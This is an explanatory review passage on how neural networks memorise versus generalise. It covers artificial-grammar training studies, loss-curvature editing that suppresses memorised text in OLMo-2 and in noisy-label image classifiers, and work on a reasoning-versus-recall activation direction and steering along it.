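*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar for which it was possible to calculate how well a perfect rule would do. The language had 60 symbols in six categories of ten. Every string contained one symbol from each of five categories in a fixed order, and one from the sixth at the beginning or end.

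The study measured how many bits of information a string contains for a model, $-\log_2 p$, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the string. If the model gives every possible string the same probability, each string contains $6\log_2 60=35.4$ bits. If it has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training data, each grammatical string contains $\log_2(2\times10^6)=20.9$ bits, which is 14.5 fewer. Any further reduction on training strings must come from memorisation. Perfect memorisation would remove only one more bit per string, because the training data contained half of all grammatical strings.

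At first, all three networks improved equally on training strings and unseen ones, approaching the 14.5-bit saving on both. The smallest network stayed there. The medium one later began to do better on training strings than on unseen ones, where it got somewhat worse, and the same change was much stronger in the largest. By the end of training, the largest network gave nearly every sampled training string a higher probability than the unseen strings it was compared with.

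Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott contrast this order with Morris and colleagues' proposal that models begin to generalise when they run out of capacity. Capacity may still explain why the networks later differed. Recording which half of the 100,000 possible five-symbol combinations occurred in training takes about 100,000 bits, or about 28,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each. Judging by their layer sizes, the three networks had roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters. The largest therefore had ample room to memorise but still learned the grammar first, while the smallest never had enough room to replace the grammar with memorised combinations.

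In a second artificial language, the researchers tested inputs that lay between the representations of real symbols. At first, the largest network treated each of these inputs like a member of the nearest category. After long training it stopped doing this, even for inputs at the centre of a category, but it still handled unseen combinations of real symbols fairly well.

In *Reason to Rote*, memorising left the rule almost intact. The tasks may explain why this differs from the grammar experiments. A sum has one correct answer, and 95% of the training labels reinforced the rule. The grammar allows ten symbols at each point, but only about five of them followed any given four symbols of the core in training. A network can lower its training loss further by giving less probability to the other five, which are the ones that test generalisation. The grammar experiments also used no weight decay,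 so nothing directly penalised the large weights that this may require.

### Memorising without a rule to build on

Models can memorise answers without learning a rule that produces them. In one of the *TRAP* experiments, an unstated rule determined each fictional job applicant's portal number from six details in their file. With the easiest rule, the models soon learned to calculate the number and had memorised almost nothing when validation loss was lowest. With harder rules, they never learned to calculate it and instead linked each number to the applicant's name and ID. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to produce a memorised answer when given another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components.

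Memorised answers therefore don't always depend on a rule. *Reason to Rote* covers only cases where the network has already learned a rule that applies to the question and a few labels contradict it. The bridge-entity experiment is good evidence that memorised answers depend on the rule in those cases, but both tasks were artificial, and the networks saw the same data about 400 to 600 times. Eichin and colleagues did not test wrong labels in pretraining. Researchers could do so by adding invented facts to the pretraining data, as Sobotka and colleagues did, but making a few of them break the pattern.

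## Separating memorisation from reasoning by loss curvature

Frequency filtration requires knowing what form a rule takes in the weights, and nobody knows this for photographs or ordinary text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used the curvature of the loss to sort the parts of each weight matrix by how strongly the model's performance on the data as a whole depends on them.

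### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Suppose training has finished and someone moves the weights a small distance *t* in some direction. At the bottom of a valley the loss has no slope, so it changes by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\,c\,t^2$$

where *c*, the second derivative of the loss, is the curvature in that direction. If *c* is large, a small move does a lot of damage. If *c* is close to zero, the valley floor is flat and the move hardly matters.

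Earlier studies measured the loss on one example at a time and found high curvature for memorised examples. A stored answer depends on precise settings of certain weights, so disturbing them ruins it. But the loss on a dataset is an average over examples, and so is its curvature. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, a direction that stores the answer to just one of them might have a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.01. A direction that belongs to a circuit used by every example might have a curvature of 1 for each, which averages to 1. The dataset's loss is therefore 100 times flatter along the memorising direction than along the shared one, even though the memorising direction is 100 times sharper for its own example.

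Each memorised example has its own sharp directions, which mostly differ from those of other memorised examples, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore damage memorised answers most.

### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix

A model with 7 billion weights has more than $10^{19}$ second derivatives, far too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix *W* separately. The matrix turns incoming activations *a* into outputs *Wa*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Averaging over a sample of text gives two covariance matrices:

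$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\mathsf T}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\mathsf T}]$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of *A* are perpendicular patterns of activation, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared strength of pattern *j*. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of *G* are patterns of output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds to pattern *i*.

Each pair of patterns defines a component $u_iv_j^{\mathsf T}$, which detects the input pattern $v_j and produces the output pattern $u_i$. Adding a small amount ε of this component to *W* changes the loss on one example by about $\varepsilon\,(g\cdot u_i)(v_j\cdot a)$. If activations and gradients vary independently, the average square of that change is $\varepsilon^2\lambda_i\mu_j$, so $\lambda_i\mu_j$ serves as the estimate of curvature. This estimate requires gradients from answers drawn from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labels.

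The matrix is a weighted sum of these components, with coefficients $C_{ij}=u_i^{\mathsf T}Wv_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest $\lambda_i\mu_j$ until they account for a chosen share ρ of the total, and sets the other coefficients to zero:

$$W'=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\mathsf T}$$

As a small example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

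The two inputs usually rise and fall together, so the pattern (1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 9 and the pattern (1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 1.

| Input pattern | Output | Curvature, $\lambda_i\mu_j$ | Coefficient, $C_{ij}$ | Kept at ρ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | First | 36 | 2.83 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | Second | 9 | 1.41 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | First | 4 | 1.41 | No |
| (1, −1) | Second | 1 | 1.41 | No |

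The first two components make up 45 of the total of 50, and keeping only those gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), both matrices give (4, 2). For (1, −1), the original gives (2, 2) and the edited matrix gives (0, 0). If the network had stored an unusual example using the (1, −1) pattern, the edit would erase that memory.

The ranking ignores the coefficients, although removing a large one does more damage than removing a small one with the same curvature. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent attempt to reproduce the method, aims to compare the original ranking with one that multiplies the curvature by the coefficient's squared magnitude, $|C_{ij}|^2$.

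### Suppressing recitation in a language model

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. They estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly.

Memorised and ordinary text used the same components, but to different degrees. At the input to layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, memorised text activated the flattest half of the components 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

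The researchers then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, with ρ at 60%. They compared the result with two other methods. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given list of passages but still predicts other text well. The other method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components without using any data, then removes the weakest. The table shows the share of passages each model still recited, first from held-out training text and then from historical quotations not used to set up the edits.

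| Model | Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7 billion | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7 billion | Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7 billion | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1 billion | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1 billion | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1 billion | Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
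| 1 billion | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 is a noticeable increase of 0.18 in average loss. In the smaller model, the curvature edit raised perplexity more than BalancedSubnet did.

BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of passage it was trained on, whereas the curvature edit also worked on quotations that weren't used to make the edit. But in the larger model SVD did almost as well, so most of that advantage didn't require curvature information. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weakest SVD components may happen to lie in flat directions, but they did not test this directly. In the smaller model the curvature edit had a clearer lead over SVD.

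On memorised prompts, BalancedSubnet often made the model repeat the word "measure", while the curvature edit usually left it writing plausible but different text. The edited model still correctly continued some memorised text, such as the opening of the US Constitution. When the researchers varied the position of the prompt, the average stretch of recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back. The curvature estimate doesn't use known memorised passages, but the researchers needed some to choose which layers to edit.

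### Recovering the right label

Image classifiers trained on some wrong labels provide a stricter test, because each mislabelled image they memorise also has a correct label that the network might be able to predict. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. They edited the first and last feed-forward layers.

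| Edit | Wrong labels reproduced | Correct labels given for the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Without further training, the edited network gave the correct label for two thirds of the images it had learned to mislabel. As in modular addition, suppressing the memorised errors exposed an ability they had been overriding, but this time the edit didn't require anyone to specify the form of the rule. The curvature edit worked clearly better than SVD on this task. With stronger weight decay during training, the two kinds of image differed more in which components they activated.

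In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in a small image classifier, computing the curvature of each layer without the K-FAC approximation. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR10. Keeping only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer preserved nearly all of the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. Curvature did not separate the two in the last layer, where accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers restored more directions.

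With 10% wrong labels, the result also depended on the images used to measure curvature. Correctly labelled images gave a good separation across the whole network. When the sample included mislabelled images, the separation remained only in some individual layers. The calculation doesn't use the labels, but the network's predictions on mislabelled images depend on the stored errors, which probably makes the directions that store them look sharper. This makes the method less useful when nobody knows which examples are correctly labelled.

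Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small transformer on sequences of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, which it had to infer from the sequence. It became good at inferring new rules, then got worse as it memorised the rules in its training set, much as pair counting faded in the Markov-chain networks. Keeping only the sharpest directions in one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, while the same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse. The weights had therefore kept some of the general ability after the network's performance on new rules declined.

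### Which abilities depend on the flat directions

The edit to OLMo-2 also affected tasks that involve no recitation. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
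| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Facts about named people and things, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The edit left performance on logic and reading largely intact, but it reduced recall of facts and reduced arithmetic most. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Scores on maths problems therefore seem to have fallen largely because of calculation errors.

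The improvement in Boolean logic is less convincing. It amounts to 12 questions out of 250, and the paper's worked example of better reasoning contains an error. The edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, as the original did, but still reaches the correct final answer.

*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same curvature approximation to confine new edits to flat directions, so that they don't disturb a model's existing abilities. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest checking such edits for damage to arithmetic and rare facts in particular.

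### A spectrum or two kinds of solution

Merullo and colleagues describe the scores as a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning, but a smooth decline across tasks does not rule out two distinct kinds of circuit. If an edit destroyed every memorising circuit and left every rule intact, a task in which 30% of the correct answers relied on memory would keep 70% of its score. Many tasks mix the two. For example, a maths problem can require both reading and calculation.

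The results on individual facts are better evidence of a gradation, because the edit affected some stored facts much more than others. Accuracy barely changed for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% for one of the rarest, the link between a company and its chief executive. The ranking by frequency is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

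Components vary gradually in how widely the model uses them, which is different from whether they implement a rule. The 28 neurons that carry much of the addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B form an organised rule, but most sentences contain no sums. Such a rule would look flat when curvature is averaged over ordinary text, and the edit would remove it along with the memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions used for arithmetic may hold precise structure instead of memorised sums. Measuring curvature on a large and varied set of sums could help to decide between the two, because the directions of a general rule should then become sharp, while those that store single sums should stay flat.

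Some components may also serve both memorisation and reasoning, since memorised answers in *Reason to Rote* relied on the rule's intermediate steps. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, calls the method immature and sometimes heavy-handed.

### One direction for reasoning and recall

Other researchers have looked for the difference in a model's activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that call for reasoning, such as maths problems, with questions that call for recall, such as the capital of a country. They recorded the residual stream *h* at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

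$$r=\overline{h}_{\text{reasoning}}-\overline{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two groups mostly fell on opposite sides of a boundary along this direction, across subjects and languages. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both memorisation and reasoning, lay near the boundary. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored how much reasoning each question in one large exam set required, and in Llama-3-8B these scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along *r*.

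The correlation may not be evidence of a spectrum, because GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5, half of the full scale, to the score of any question that contained numbers. A direction that only detected numbers would also correlate with the score. The type of question also doesn't determine how a model answers it, since a model can recite the solution to a familiar maths problem or work out a fact from others it knows.

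Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B's activations on 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction in the activations separated the two types with 99.75% accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%, so the direction may mostly indicate what a question is about.

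Nabi then examined a version of the model that had been further trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A direction recalculated in this version still separated the groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The average cosine between the two was 0.45, an angle of about 63°, and the angle reached 80° in the middle layers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, published two months earlier, had reported almost no turning. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and the direction turned by 5.75° and 4.86°. The original direction also remained about as good at classifying questions. They did test this stability, although Nabi describes it as an untested assumption of their method.

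Both results can be right. Xia and colleagues penalised their models for moving far from the starting point, whereas Nabi used a public model whose training settings are unknown. Nabi also never applied the old direction to the new model, where it might still have separated the groups even though the direction had turned. Whether a direction lasts probably depends on how much the training changes the model, so researchers need to check each time.

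### Steering between the two modes

If the direction controls how a model answers, pushing the activations along it should change performance. Hong and colleagues added a multiple of *r* to the residual stream while the model was answering:

$$h'=h+\alpha r$$

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for recall. Accuracy rose in most cases, though by very different amounts. On the exam questions that required reasoning, Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7%, while Mistral-7B improved only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points.

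The researchers chose the sign of α for each dataset and tuned its size on validation questions, so the model did not have to select the mode itself. The exam questions had ten options, and OLMo-2 started at 11.3%, about the level of guessing. Part of its gain may come from answering in the required form. In another test, steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21% on 184 questions that seemed to have triggered the wrong mode. But the researchers had selected only questions that the model got wrong, and switching at random to one of the other nine options would correct about 11% of them.

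Changing the numbers in familiar problems is a more informative test. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt them more on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with altered numbers, than on GSM8K itself, where a slight push helped a little. This would be expected if the models had memorised some of the GSM8K problems, and it links the direction to how the models answer as well as to the topic.

Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, tried to make the choice of mode automatic. A probe estimates a score *m* between 0 and 1 for how far the model is relying on memory, and this score sets the strength of the push:

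$$h'=h+\alpha\,m\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *v* is the average activation on reasoning prompts minus the average on recall prompts. Steering raised Llama-3-8B's score from 62.1% to 68.3% on GSM8K and from 55.4% to 61.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Steering too strongly or in the wrong layer reduced the benefit.

Zhang trained the probe to tell GSM8K problems from TruthfulQA questions, the same two sources used for the evaluation. The probe could succeed by recognising the source, without detecting memorisation. The gain on GSM8K is also puzzling, because the probe learned to score such problems near zero, which should have made the push very weak.

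Xia and colleagues used the direction in training instead. Their method rewards varied answers on the reasoning side of the direction and penalises answers on the recall side that differ from those on the reasoning side. On competition problems from 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% at the first attempt, compared with 10.4% after standard reinforcement learning and 15.6% with the best competing method. On the reasoning side were 60.0% of its answers, compared with 45.8% for that competing method, but training had directly rewarded this share. The model also scored 93% on GSM-Symbolic, compared with 85% for the best alternative tested, which is better evidence that it depended less on familiar wording and numbers. To find out whether the gain comes from separating reasoning from recall, researchers could repeat the training with a direction that separates questions only by topic.
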